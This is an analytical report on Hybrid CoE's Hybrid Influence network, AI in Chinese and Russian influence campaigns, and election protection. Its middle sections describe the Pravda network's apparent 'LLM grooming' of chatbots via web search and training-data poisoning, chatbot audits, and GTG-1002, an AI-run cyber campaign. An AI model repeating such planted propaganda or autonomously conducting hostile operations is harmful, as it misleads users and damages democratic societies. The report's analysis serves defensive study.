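# Hybrid CoE's Community of Interest on Hybrid Influence: its work on information manipulation, elections and AI

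## What the Hybrid Influence network is and how it works

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) is an international expert organisation in Helsinki. It serves the European Union, NATO and 35 Participating States, which are EU or NATO countries that have joined the Centre and pay it a yearly fee. Much of its work runs through three networks of practitioners, which it calls Communities of Interest. One of them, the Community of Interest on Hybrid Influence, studies how hostile states and the groups working for them try to sway democratic countries. Hybrid CoE says the network aims to equip practitioners in EU and NATO countries to identify, deter and respond to such attempts. The network publishes analysis, trains officials and brings them together, but it cannot take down websites, impose sanctions or expel diplomats, because those decisions belong to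 governments and the EU.

### Hybrid threats and hybrid influence

A hybrid threat is coordinated hostile action that targets a democracy's systemic vulnerabilities while staying hard to detect or attribute. Attribution means establishing, with stated confidence, who is behind an operation. Hybrid CoE's *Hybrid threats as a concept* adds that the attacker exploits the boundaries between war and peace, internal and external security, and local, national and international authority. The attacker aims to influence decisions to its own benefit and the target's harm. The means include information manipulation, cyberattacks, economic coercion, covert political manoeuvring and threats of military force.

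A hybrid operation always combines several tools, but "not all combinations are hybrid", according to *The Landscape of Hybrid Threats* (Giannopoulos, Smith and Theocharidou, 2021), the conceptual model that the Centre developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The model lists tools in 13 domains, from infrastructure and space to culture and law. The tools include foreign direct investment and the financing of think tanks, which are usually lawful and harmless.

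Hybrid influence is the part of this activity that seeks covert sway over a society or its decisions. Disinformation and election interference are familiar examples, and Hybrid CoE also includes using migration as pressure and exploiting identity issues to divide a society. All states try to influence one another, and Giannopoulos and colleagues use openness to distinguish ordinary diplomacy from hybrid influence. Conventional influence has declared goals, whereas in hybrid influence the attacker first works on the population, local authorities and institutions, then begins covert influencing once it has a foothold inside the target. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because an attacker uses hybrid activity to support policies that may be legitimate in themselves.

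The same model divides hybrid activity into three successive phases, called priming, destabilisation and coercion. Hybrid influence belongs to priming, when the attacker works patiently to get the target to make harmful decisions of its own accord. It studies a society's divisions, builds economic leverage and interferes in ways that make events harder for the target to understand. At this stage, even the attacker may not know whether it will later use force. Operations and campaigns intensify during destabilisation, and coercion means hybrid warfare. An attacker can also de-escalate, or change its mix of tools instead of increasing the pressure, and either move helps to disguise its aims.

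Ukraine is the Centre's main example of escalation. Before February 2022, Russia used disinformation, cyberattacks and diplomatic coercion there and co-opted officials. When these methods failed to achieve its objectives, it launched a full-scale war. But the earlier campaign had already included undeclared military intervention in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, so the phases overlapped heavily.

The phases are based mostly on the Centre's reviews of Russian- and Chinese-language strategic writing, which is decent evidence of how some strategists think but weaker evidence of what their governments do. The term "priming" comes from psychology, where researchers' evaluations of priming effects vary widely, as Giannopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. The model is useful for sorting incidents, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a given disinformation campaign is to lead to anything worse.

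### Information manipulation, disinformation and FIMI

Disinformation is false information spread deliberately to harm a group, an organisation or a country, and one person can spread it with a single post. Information manipulation is a coordinated campaign that spreads false or knowingly distorted information with the political intention to cause harm. When the campaign comes from abroad, the EU calls it foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). *Disinformation In Cognitive Warfare, FIMI, Hybrid Threats* treats FIMI and hybrid threats as complementary concepts, which is compatible with the Centre's usage. An attacker may run a FIMI campaign on its own or combine it with sabotage, hacking or economic pressure.

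Hybrid influence can work without falsehood. Giannopoulos and colleagues cite the files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, which they say the Kremlin leaked 48 hours before the 2017 French presidential election. Such a leak can do damage through its timing, whether or not the documents are genuine.

An inauthentic account is a social media account that hides who runs it or pretends to be someone else. Organic engagement means views, shares and replies from real users rather than from accounts a campaign controls. A campaign may publish thousands of posts through inauthentic accounts and get almost no organic engagement, in which case the number of posts is a poor measure of its influence.

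### Origins, governance and money

The Centre grew out of two decisions in 2016. On 6 April the European Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs invited member states to consider founding a centre to build resilience to hybrid threats through research, training and exercises. On 6 December the Council of the EU and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, endorsed joint proposals encouraging their members to support it. According to Hybrid CoE's *Establishment*, nine states signed the founding memorandum on 11 April 2017: Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, France, Germany and the United States. Membership grew every year until 2024, when Albania joined and Hybrid CoE announced that every EU and NATO country was taking part.

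The Centre is autonomous and has legal personality under Finnish law. Representatives of the Participating States sit on its Steering Board, which approves the work programme, the budget, the fees and the admission of new members. EU and NATO staff attend by invitation. A secretariat in Helsinki runs the daily work under Teija Tiilikainen, director since 2019. Hybrid CoE says her second term lasts until the end of 2029. Ukraine is not a Participating State but has had an enhanced partnership with the Centre since Russia's 2022 invasion.

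Hybrid CoE puts its annual core budget at 5 million euros. Finland pays about half, and fees from the 35 Participating States cover the rest, at an average of a little over 70,000 euros per state. This is a small budget for so wide a subject, so the Centre also uses staff seconded by governments and draws most of its expertise from outside networks of more than 3,000 practitioners and experts from governments, the EU, NATO, companies and universities. Both bring in people who have handled real cases. Representatives of the member governments approve the work programme, which ties the Centre's agenda to what those governments want to study.

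### The three Communities of Interest

The Centre's networks cover Hybrid Influence, Vulnerabilities and Resilience, and Strategy and Defence. *Helsinki Countering Hybrid Threats*, an early account from Defense.info, describes how the first two divided their work. Vulnerabilities and Resilience dealt with the target's weak points in legal resilience, maritime security and energy. Hybrid Influence looks at the behaviour, activities and tools of an attacker trying to gain influence.

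Its stated interests are fourfold:

- disinformation and the use of AI
- election interference and other attempts to subvert democracy
- non-state actors and proxy groups
- methods to deter them.

The network's work on AI mainly covers generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, and increasingly agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The Western Balkans have since also become a regional focus.

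Britain has led the network from its early days. The current director, Martha Turnbull, is a British diplomat who took up the post on 29 May 2024, according to Hybrid CoE's *Martha Turnbull appointed Director of Community of Interest on Hybrid Influence*. She was previously a deputy head of the UK's State Threats Unit, responsible for analysis, data and open-source reporting, and Hybrid CoE's *Martha Turnbull* describes her as seconded from the UK government. Other countries have led parts of the work. In May 2020, according to Hybrid CoE, Sweden led a sub-group on non-state actors.

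Members exchange experience informally and test ideas on one another. The network's first outreach seminar, in Vilnius, brought together about 80 participants to discuss influence operations in the Baltic Sea region, with panels of academics and practitioners. In August 2025 the Centre hosted a workshop of the Partnership for Peace Consortium, an outside body, on states' use of proxies. *Proxies in Hybrid Operations* lists academics, practitioners and analysts from 12 countries, including Georgia, Moldova, Israel and the United States. The network's written work ranges from short analyses of AI to guidance on protecting elections, and its training includes wargames in which officials play through a fictional campaign.

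Hybrid CoE's *Communities of Interest reaching out in Vilnius* sets a demanding standard by which a community succeeds if its existence improves its members' capacity to respond to hybrid threats. Counts of seminars, papers and trained officials cannot show whether a community meets it. The Centre would need to know what a ministry did differently because of these activities, but much of what ministries do in this field is confidential.

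### An example: Russia's non-state actors

The network's remit includes proxies. *Handbook on the role of non-state actors in Russian hybrid threats* (Volāns, Rauta and colleagues, December 2025) is a good example of what Hybrid CoE offers practitioners on the subject. This long handbook sorts the groups that Russia uses into five categories. The Centre for Finance and Security at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wrote two of the chapters.

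| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Armed | private military companies, criminal networks, "disposable agents" |
| Cyber | state-controlled hacking groups, hacktivists, cybercriminals |
| Propaganda and disinformation | media outlets, influencers, PR agencies |
| Social and political | think tanks, compatriot organisations, parties, lobbyists |
| Economic and financial | oligarchs, state-aligned companies, sanctions-evasion enablers |

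Using such groups is cheap and lets the Kremlin deny involvement. The propaganda chapter describes a shift since 2022 towards private firms that imitate legitimate actors. One of them, the PR company Social Design Agency, runs information operations around the world and, according to the handbook, answers to Sergey Kiriyenko of Russia's Presidential Administration. Older channels have also adapted. The Baltic states have blocked Russian television, but Latvian journalists found that its programmes still reached local viewers through YouTube and mobile apps.

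Much of the handbook's practical value is in its treatment of attribution. Under international law, a state is responsible for a group's conduct if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have disagreed about how much control is needed. In Nicaragua's case against the United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required effective control over the particular acts. In the Tadić case (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, meaning that the state must fund and equip the group and help to coordinate or plan its activities, but need not order each offence. Under the effective control test, a government that pays a propaganda firm and leaves the details to it may escape responsibility.

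Even with proof of control, the conduct must also breach an international obligation. No rule specifically addresses disinformation or election meddling, though some cases may violate the principle of non-intervention.

Analysts also struggle to establish the facts. Volāns and colleagues, drawing on the RUSI researcher Matthew Redhead, suggest that investigators can at best show a probable relationship between a state and a group, and a match between their aims. Even a close match does not prove that the state gave orders, because groups sometimes guess what Vladimir Putin would like and act on their own.

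For this reason the handbook warns against looking for a master plan, since it finds that Russia's use of these groups rarely reflects a coherent grand strategy and involves a good deal of opportunism and improvisation. This is hard to reconcile with the Centre's own definition of hybrid threats as coordinated and synchronised action. The handbook partly resolves the conflict by explaining that Russia's intelligence services usually decide to start hostile activity, while a poorly functioning mix of state and non-state actors carries it out. The definition therefore fits the operations that the services begin, but it fits less well when a hacker or a website owner acts on a guess about what Moscow wants.

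Volāns and colleagues acknowledge that their table of links between Russian institutions and non-state groups relies on incomplete public sources and does not assess how much control the state has. They list the degree of Kremlin control, and the scale and hierarchy of the propaganda system, among the questions for further research. Officials can use the handbook to learn which kinds of group to look for, but it will seldom be enough to establish who ordered a particular operation. Rauta's *Countering state-sponsored proxies* addresses policy, applying the Centre's earlier work on deterrence to these groups.

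### The US withdrawal

The United States helped found the Centre and is now the only EU or NATO country outside it. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from a long list of international organisations on the general ground that membership was contrary to US interests. He gave no separate reason for leaving the Centre.

Hybrid CoE responded that the United States had been fully engaged in its activities since 2017. Tiilikainen called the decision regrettable, said the Centre was clarifying the practical implications with Washington, and hoped that cooperation would continue in another form. The Centre dates the withdrawal itself to February 2026.

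Cost is a weak argument for leaving if the US fee was close to the average. The main argument for staying is that, according to Hybrid CoE, no other body brings the EU and NATO together for joint work and exercises in this field. The United States, NATO's largest military power, no longer has a seat on the board that approves the Centre's programme. It has also been a target of foreign interference, most prominently by Russia in the 2016 presidential election. However, it remains in NATO and can share analysis with allies there or bilaterally. By leaving, it gave up influence over a forum for training and advice but lost no operational capability.

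The US withdrawal has had modest visible effects so far. The United States has lost its vote on the work programme, and the Centre has lost a fee-payer and a possible source of seconded staff. The core budget is still 5 million euros, with 35 states contributing. According to Hybrid CoE's *Spring Steering Board meeting brings Participating States together in Vienna*, about 80 stakeholders from those states attended the meeting and side events from 1 to 3 June 2026, and Turnbull presented the main conclusions of a forthcoming report on the Western Balkans. A loss of American expertise or informal contacts would be harder to detect from attendance and budget figures. Some of the Centre's publications, including the handbook, still list 36 Participating States, the correct number before the withdrawal.

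## The studies of AI in Chinese, Russian and other influence campaigns

In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, Hanhijärvi (2026) examined how China and Russia have built AI into their strategies, national capabilities and operations for manipulating information abroad. The paper is Hybrid CoE's most detailed study of AI in influence campaigns. Hanhijärvi's main conclusion is that both countries have so far added AI to older methods, and that most of their AI-aided campaigns drew little organic engagement.

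Hanhijärvi combined desk research with an expert workshop that the Centre held in September 2025, when data collection ended. The contributors included researchers from the UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, the Mercator Institute for China Studies and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. The study covers propaganda and disinformation, but not cyberattacks or electronic warfare.

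Much of the evidence on operations comes from threat reports by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which are good sources on what people do with those companies' own products. OpenAI can catch a propagandist who uses ChatGPT but cannot see one who runs a Chinese model on a private server. The public record therefore probably overstates how much Chinese operators depend on Western tools.

The Centre's earlier papers on AI were mostly forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 working paper, treated the technology as a catalyst for hybrid warfare. A year later, *The future of cyberspace and hybrid threats* listed AI's growing disruptive use as one of three trends in the cyber domain. In *AI-based technologies in hybrid conflict* (2022), Mazzucchi expected weaker military powers and non-state groups to benefit as the tools became easier to obtain, and urged European governments to learn to detect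 deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Mazzucchi's point about access has held up well, and Russia is the best example.

### What China and Russia want from AI, and what they can build

The table sets out Hanhijärvi's comparison of the two countries as of September 2025.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | 2017 plan to become a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030 | 2019 strategy running to 2030, vague and left largely to companies |
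| Guiding concept | "Three Warfares": shape public opinion, foreign decision-makers and the legal environment | "Information confrontation": continuous conflict in the information domain |
| Strengths | large AI industry, strong models, vast stores of user data | long experience of aggressive campaigns, readiness to experiment |
| Constraints | censorship rules, and a chip industry at least five years behind the American one | sanctions, scarce investment and talent, dependence on foreign hardware |

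Researchers in China's army have wanted to use AI on foreign social media since at least 2018. They hoped it would produce inauthentic content more efficiently, read users' moods in real time and sustain astroturfing (faking grassroots support). They also worried about Western "biases" built into foreign tools, which gave China another reason to develop its own.

According to Hanhijärvi, Chinese operators have increasingly moved from flooding platforms with favourable posts to influencing individual users through algorithms. Chinese scholars call the emerging doctrine "algorithmic cognitive warfare". It requires large amounts of precise data about people, which the Chinese state is well placed to get. Laws passed in 2017 help the state use data that Chinese companies collect, and its close ties to the private sector let it use commercial innovations for security purposes.

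GoLaxy is a Chinese technology company with close links to the security services and the military. Its system mines data across social media platforms and tracks the sentiments of specific users. It then uses generative AI to write content suited to each user, and can keep up a conversation that adapts to their replies. Leaked documents revealed that China had used the company's technology to monitor public opinion and create operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong.

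The leak is strong evidence of what GoLaxy built and whom it worked for, but much weaker evidence that the technology succeeded. Hanhijärvi takes the description of it as "a highly efficient propaganda engine" from an opinion essay in the *New York Times*, and gives no figures on how many people the system reached or persuaded.

Russia has its own generative models, including Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, but it can't spare the resources to build specialised systems for influence work. Hanhijärvi argues that it doesn't need them, because Russian strategy aims to create confusion through volume and constant experiment, and commercial tools are good enough for that. A campaign needs data mining and a custom system to tailor messages to what individual Taiwanese voters are ready to believe, but it can fill a hundred fake news sites with just a cheap tool for rewriting articles.

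Chinese operators use Western products too. They have asked American chatbots to help debug code and analyse social media, and some used OpenAI's tools to write internal documents on how to run future operations. If American companies shut them all out, they could switch to Chinese models, which were only three to six months behind in 2025. Russian operators would have a harder time, though they might also turn to Chinese models. Hanhijärvi regards Russia's technological cooperation with China as a possible source of future capability, but finds little sign of joint influence work. The two countries appear to echo each other's messages only when their interests happen to align.

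### What the campaigns did with AI

Spamouflage is a network of thousands of inauthentic accounts that has operated since 2017 under the guidance of China's Ministry of Public Security. It has used AI-generated news anchors against Taiwanese officials and AI-generated faces for accounts posing as Americans. Other China-linked operators have used AI to translate posts and articles, imitate American accents in voiceovers and write comments attacking Chinese dissidents.

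The Russian PR company Social Design Agency runs both Doppelganger and Matryoshka. Doppelganger's operators used generative AI to translate, plagiarise and edit real news articles for sites that mimic legitimate media. CopyCop, a Russian campaign in which the American fugitive John Mark Dougan is a central figure, did the same and invented journalists for its hundreds of sites. Matryoshka relied more on video, including a series in which fake "experts" repeated Russian claims about Ukraine.

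Much of this was crude. Hanhijärvi rates most of CopyCop's images as medium to low quality, and notes that Russian operators used older machine translation of the Google Translate type alongside their new tools. AI made production cheaper and let the same small teams work in more languages, but the basic methods of impersonating a trusted outlet and faking a crowd were already in use.

AI made content cheaper to produce, but Hanhijärvi finds that most AI-aided operations from both countries attracted few real users, even when they posted on several platforms at once. Some of the paper's own examples are exceptions. A set of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube accounts with AI voiceovers drew over 120 million views before researchers exposed it in December 2023, although view counts don't distinguish real viewers from automated ones. China-linked operators also placed long anti-American articles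 in mainstream Latin American media, which gave them access to an established audience.

Hanhijärvi also writes that the volume and aggression of Russia's campaigns give them considerable potential to influence societies. This claim has less support. It assumes that a large volume of misleading content wears down trust even if no single item gets much engagement. That is plausible, but the effects of disinformation are hard to measure, and engagement figures can't confirm it. Leaked documents also show that Russian operators treat Western media attention as a "metric of success", so anyone who publishes on a failed operation can help its organisers present it as a successful one.

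### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and publish pro-Kremlin material. Hanhijärvi counts more than 200 of them, mostly in English but also in smaller languages such as Irish and Welsh. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Hardly anyone reads the articles, and one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder, a technology news site.

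The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suggested in February 2025 that the network was writing for chatbots. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on. It argued that the more pro-Russian text there is on the web, the more of it will end up in a model.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of their answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Hanhijärvi relays reports that the network had infiltrated the training data of popular chatbots. She concedes that it is hard to prove this was its purpose, but she takes the appearance of its sites in Wikipedia articles, notes on X and chatbot answers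 as a sign that it had manipulated search results, web crawlers and training data.

That inference runs together two routes by which a false story can reach a chatbot's answer:

- **Training.** Developers train a model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and the model retains patterns from that text. A false story absorbed in this way can affect answers until developers correct or replace the model.
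- **Web search.** Many chatbots look up current pages when a user asks a question, then summarise what they find. A false story found in this way affects that answer, and the problem goes away if the search service stops returning the site.

When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, search is a likelier explanation than training. NewsGuard's test could not distinguish between the two. The test included stories from as late as February 2025, and NewsGuard published the results in early March, so the models can hardly have learned the newest stories in training. If they repeated those stories, they must have got them from a search or from the wording of the question.

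The wording of NewsGuard's prompts may have mattered a great deal. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objected that two-thirds of them either tried to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts. It also objected that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation when they only advised caution about an unverified claim. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

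Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a different audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in a peer-reviewed journal. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The UTS writer also tried two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called them false.

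The 33% and 5% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the two audits used different methods. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread and included prompts designed to draw out errors, while Alyukov and colleagues put a different set of questions to fewer chatbots. Their audit is preliminary, and its 13 prompts are too few to settle the matter. Neither percentage measures how often people come across Russian propaganda in everyday chatbot use. But the lower figure does show that the one-third rate doesn't apply to chatbots in general, though people often quote it as if it did. *TildeOpen LLM* still cites it without this qualification.

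Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, which are subjects for which a search returns few legitimate sources. If only a Pravda site has covered an invented scandal, a chatbot that searches for the scandal will find that site. This can happen without anyone manipulating the model.

It doesn't rule out manipulation of the web, however. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. The legal and security publication Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from cases in which chatbots pick up a story as a side effect of its wide spread through fringe outlets. Outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart from a chatbot's answer alone.

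Propaganda could still, in principle, enter AI models through their training data, as the title of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) states. When Tilde's developers prepared the training text for their model, they excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language material by topic. They believed they were the first to do so. Their precaution shows that a developer can reduce the risk, but not that other companies' models had absorbed the network's articles. The number of articles alone is a poor guide to how much a model absorbs, because developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network produces no original content and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Many of its millions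 of articles may therefore be removed as duplicates.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hanhijärvi's paper makes. Chatbots have cited Pravda sites, most likely through search and most often where better sources were missing, but nobody has shown that the network changed what a major model learned in training. Hanhijärvi's paper doesn't address the objection from Alyukov and colleagues because they published it in October 2025, a month after the paper's data collection ended. The case also fits poorly in a study of how propagandists use AI, since a network that mostly copies articles is better evidence that they now aim content at AI systems.

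### Does AI add to the threat or alter it?

Hybrid CoE's short paper *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (October 2026), by Tinna Þuríður Sigurðardóttir of the Central Bank of Iceland and Martin Cvetko of NATO's cyber defence centre, sorts the uses of AI into three clusters, according to its abstract. Attackers can use AI to shape a society's perceptions by generating and amplifying content, to penetrate digital systems by probing for weaknesses and exploiting them, and to direct their efforts by sensing and targeting. The abstract concludes that AI does more than add tools and "structurally alters existing threats".

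This differs from Hanhijärvi's finding that AI had only added to Russia's toolkit and had yet to transform China's tactics comprehensively. Most of the difference comes from scope and date. Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko wrote for the Centre's Strategy and Defence network a year after Hanhijärvi's evidence ended, and they covered hybrid threats as a whole, including the cyberattacks she excluded. Both papers could be right if AI changes hacking a great deal but propaganda only a little.

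If the studies disagree, it is about the shaping of perceptions. Hanhijärvi's more modest judgement is better supported, since it rests on named operations and their outcomes. GoLaxy is the strongest case for the other side, because a system that picks out individuals and interacts with each of them does something different in kind from writing posts faster. It is as much a tool for sensing and targeting as for generating content.

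Events since September 2025 give some reason to expect more change. Łukasiewicz-ITECH's *Hybrid Threats Accountability and Resilience* (2026), a Polish policy paper, cites the Council of the EU on "bot factories" that work across platforms and languages. With AI, their operators can quickly redirect them to a new issue or country, so they no longer have to build a new network of accounts for each campaign. This changes how operators organise and supply campaigns, but audiences in the new country may ignore them just as widely as audiences in the previous one did.

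Hanhijärvi named agentic AI as a future risk because it could automate everything from writing content to running the accounts that post it. By early 2026 there was a documented precedent in hacking. *AI in State-Directed Influence* (Busuioc, 2026) describes GTG-1002 as the first publicly documented large cyber campaign that AI conducted mostly by itself. Persuasion is considerably different from hacking. An AI agent trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether it has succeeded and can try something else, whereas one trying to change opinions in a foreign country gets slow and ambiguous feedback, much of it from other bots. Agents can certainly do the routine work of an influence campaign, and someone is very likely already using them for it, but GTG-1002 is not evidence of whether they make campaigns more convincing.

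Some specialists think the discussion gives AI too much attention. At a panel in Vienna in April 2026, Ali Fisher warned against "AI tunnel vision", according to *Hybrid threats*, a summary from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). Fisher argued that content matters only if it reaches people, moves through communities and changes what they do, whether or not a machine made it. Fisher's advice was that analysts should study how messages travel and which grievances and online habits an adversary exploits. *Assessing Information Ecosystems* (Csernatoni and Wanless, 2026) similarly urges governments to examine the underlying dynamics of the information environment.

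Hanhijärvi's findings mostly support Fisher's objection. Doppelganger and CopyCop had plenty of content but lacked an audience, and a better text generator would not have given them one. The articles in Latin American newspapers did better because of where they appeared. The objection applies less to a system like GoLaxy's, in which AI helps to spread the message by helping to choose the recipients and carrying on the conversation. Because these one-to-one exchanges leave few public shares or reposts, analysts who map networks would have trouble detecting them.

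## The work on protecting elections

Most of the AI-aided campaigns that Hanhijärvi studied failed to find an audience, but an attacker can damage an election without winning anyone over, for example by taking the election authority's website offline, frightening polling staff or convincing the losing side that the count was rigged. Bay (2024) explains these dangers to election officials in *Countering hybrid threats to elections*, the Centre's Research Report 12, and recommends nine areas of action.

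Sebastian Bay led Sweden's efforts to protect its 2018 and 2022 general elections. His March 2024 report combines desk research with practitioners' views, lessons from Hybrid CoE's tabletop exercises and his own experience. The framework draws heavily on Swedish practice, and Bay cautions that some of it may not suit countries with other electoral systems. His review of attacks between 2016 and 2023 is a selection of notable incidents, so it shows what attackers have tried but not how often they have tried it.

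### Four targets and their defenders

Bay sorts threats by their aim: to disrupt the conduct of an election, to undermine trust in it, or to weaken people's will and ability to vote. Attackers use physical, cyber and information attacks, often in sequence. A cyberattack may expose a weakness, which propagandists then use to cast doubt on the vote, and that doubt can lead to violence against officials. In Sweden in 2022, disinformation about mobile polling stations probably led to an arson attack.

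*Preventing election interference* (Krátka Špalková and Poleščuk, 2023), an earlier companion report, focuses more on political parties and foreign money. It compares protective measures in Ukraine, Taiwan and 14 states that belonged to the Centre at the time. Together, the two reports cover four targets.

| Target | Example of an attack | Main defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' information | text messages with false details of polling stations (United States, 2018) | election authority, journalists, fact-checkers |
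| Candidates and parties | hacking of party websites, secret foreign donations | the parties, cyber agency, campaign-finance regulator |
| Voting machinery | ransomware that disrupted the election commission's website for three days (North Macedonia, 2019) | election authority, cyber agency, police |
| Trust in the result | false claims of fraud (United States, 2020) | election authority, politicians, media |

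Different bodies handle different threats to elections because their powers and their standing with the public differ. An election authority can correct a false polling date, but it can't rule on a claim about a candidate's record without seeming to take sides. Parties own their websites, so they have to agree to any help with securing them. Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre regularly tests party websites, whereas many American parties and candidates turn down federal help because they distrust the agencies that offer it. Policing foreign donations requires a regulator that can audit accounts and impose fines.

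Trust in the result is the hardest to defend, because a losing candidate's supporters may not believe officials. Bay recommends teaching politicians how the election system works so that they don't spread false claims about it. That helps with politicians who are mistaken, but not with those who knowingly repeat false claims.

Bay judges disinformation and cyberattacks to be the most imminent threats to European elections, and finds very few verifiable attempts to change results directly. He also reports that local people or politicians were behind most recorded cases of vote buying and similar fraud, and that nobody had attributed any case to a foreign actor. That finding is now out of date, because Culeac (2025), in *Moldovan Parliamentary Elections*, describes vote-buying networks that Russia orchestrated in Moldova.

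Krátka Špalková and Poleščuk conclude that foreign states are more likely to manipulate voters over years than to attack the voting system. Yet governments focused on cyber security, which is easier for decision-makers to understand and less politically sensitive. Most of them also acted only in the last weeks before a vote and stopped once they published the results. The comparison is good evidence of what governments do but much weaker evidence of whether their measures work, a question that Krátka Špalková and Poleščuk raise but largely leave to further research.

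### The nine areas and the cooperation network

Bay's nine areas are legislation, vulnerability assessment, resilience, communication and education, cooperation, exercises, detection, response, and recovery with evaluation. He wants governments to work on them continuously, not just in election years.

Bay argues for vulnerability assessment because nobody can put a sensible probability on a hostile state attacking a particular election. Ordinary risk analysis, which weighs how likely an event is against how much harm it would do, suits recurring hazards such as floods. Under Bay's approach, officials list what the election can't do without, such as the voter register, ballot transport and the transmission of results. They then look for weaknesses that a plausible attacker could exploit, estimate the damage and fix the worst ones first.

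The framework connects those defending an election through a national election cooperation network. The European Commission has recommended that every EU member state set one up, and a European network has linked the member states' authorities since 2019. In Bay's account, based on Sweden's network, the members include every public body with a role in protecting the vote, and the election authority or another government body leads them. Before an election, they map the infrastructure together, agree on how to handle the main risks and rehearse. During the election, they combine incident reports to build a shared picture, and task forces coordinate the response. Afterwards, they review what happened.

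Suppose a post claims that a city's polling stations have closed early. Local officials check whether the claim is true and report it. The cyber agency looks for signs of a hack on the city's website, the police consider whether staff are in danger, and a media regulator can contact the platform or broadcasters. The election authority issues the correction, because it has the facts and voters expect to hear from it. Without a network, each body might see only its own part of the incident.

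In France's 2022 presidential election, Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified 60 inauthentic cases, according to IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities. Only five met the definition of foreign interference. One of them spread the claim that the government was using Dominion voting machines to skew the result towards Emmanuel Macron. Viginum alerted the interior ministry, which publicly refuted the claim.

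### What the Centre's experts said in 2025 and 2026

Bay wrote little about AI, but he noted that people had used it to fabricate evidence of election fraud in 2023, and called its future misuse a source of significant uncertainty. The Centre returned to the subject at its Beyond 2025 Conference in Helsinki on 2–3 December 2025. Nearly 70 experts from the Participating States, Moldova and Ukraine attended.

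Hybrid CoE's *Elections play a key role in safeguarding democracy* reports two different views of AI from the conference. Josef Lentsch, from the organisation Partisan, warned that disinformation targeted using AI was fragmenting public debate, and called for global norms on political AI. Samuel Stockwell of the UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security said there was little evidence that AI had affected the outcomes of recent elections, and was more concerned about its use to intimidate politicians and blur the line between reality and fiction.

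Martha Turnbull, the network's director, said the Participating States had successfully adapted their countermeasures, but Hybrid CoE's account doesn't name any governments or measures. Martin Ängeby, a senior analyst at the Centre, said monitoring threats isn't enough and urged governments to build trust in elections, secure the technical systems and enforce the law before election day.

In *Government perspective*, a 2026 Hybrid CoE interview, Turnbull said generative AI had already increased the volume of information operations, including fake audio, video and text, throughout the election cycle. She said most cyberattacks during campaigns were opportunistic and very difficult to attribute. Harassment came mainly from domestic actors and tended to target women, LGBT+ people and ethnic minorities.

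Turnbull said on both occasions that hostile actors had had "very little success" in influencing election outcomes. This is plausible if success means getting a preferred candidate into office, but harder to defend if it includes disruption, because Romania cancelled a presidential election halfway through in December 2024, which neither article mentions.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives the sequence of events that followed:

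- **28 November:** The Supreme Council of National Defence reported cyberattacks and said TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure.
- **2 December:** After a recount, the Constitutional Court validated the first round.
- **4 December:** President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes from the council's meeting.
- **6 December:** The Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election, two days before the runoff.

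In the first round of the rerun in May 2025, the nationalist George Simion led with about 41% of the vote, and the pro-European Nicușor Dan had about 21%. Dan won the runoff with about 53.6%, according to IIEA's *Romania’s 2024–2025 Presidential Election Crisis and Its Aftermath*.

The Constitutional Court objected to how the campaign was run rather than how votes were counted. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, which the judges considered inconsistent with the scale of his promotion. They found that material promoting him lacked the labels required by electoral law, and that his campaign had exploited platform algorithms and used AI without transparency. Summaries of the ruling, including *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), don't describe any specific AI-made content, so the case is poor evidence that such content changed votes.

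It is on record that Georgescu declared zero spending, but the findings about promotion and hidden money rest largely on the intelligence notes, and he complained that he had no chance to answer them. The European Court of Human Rights didn't decide whether he was right, because it declared his application inadmissible. Its main reason was that the right to free elections, which he invoked, applies to electing a legislature and not to a presidential election like Romania's.

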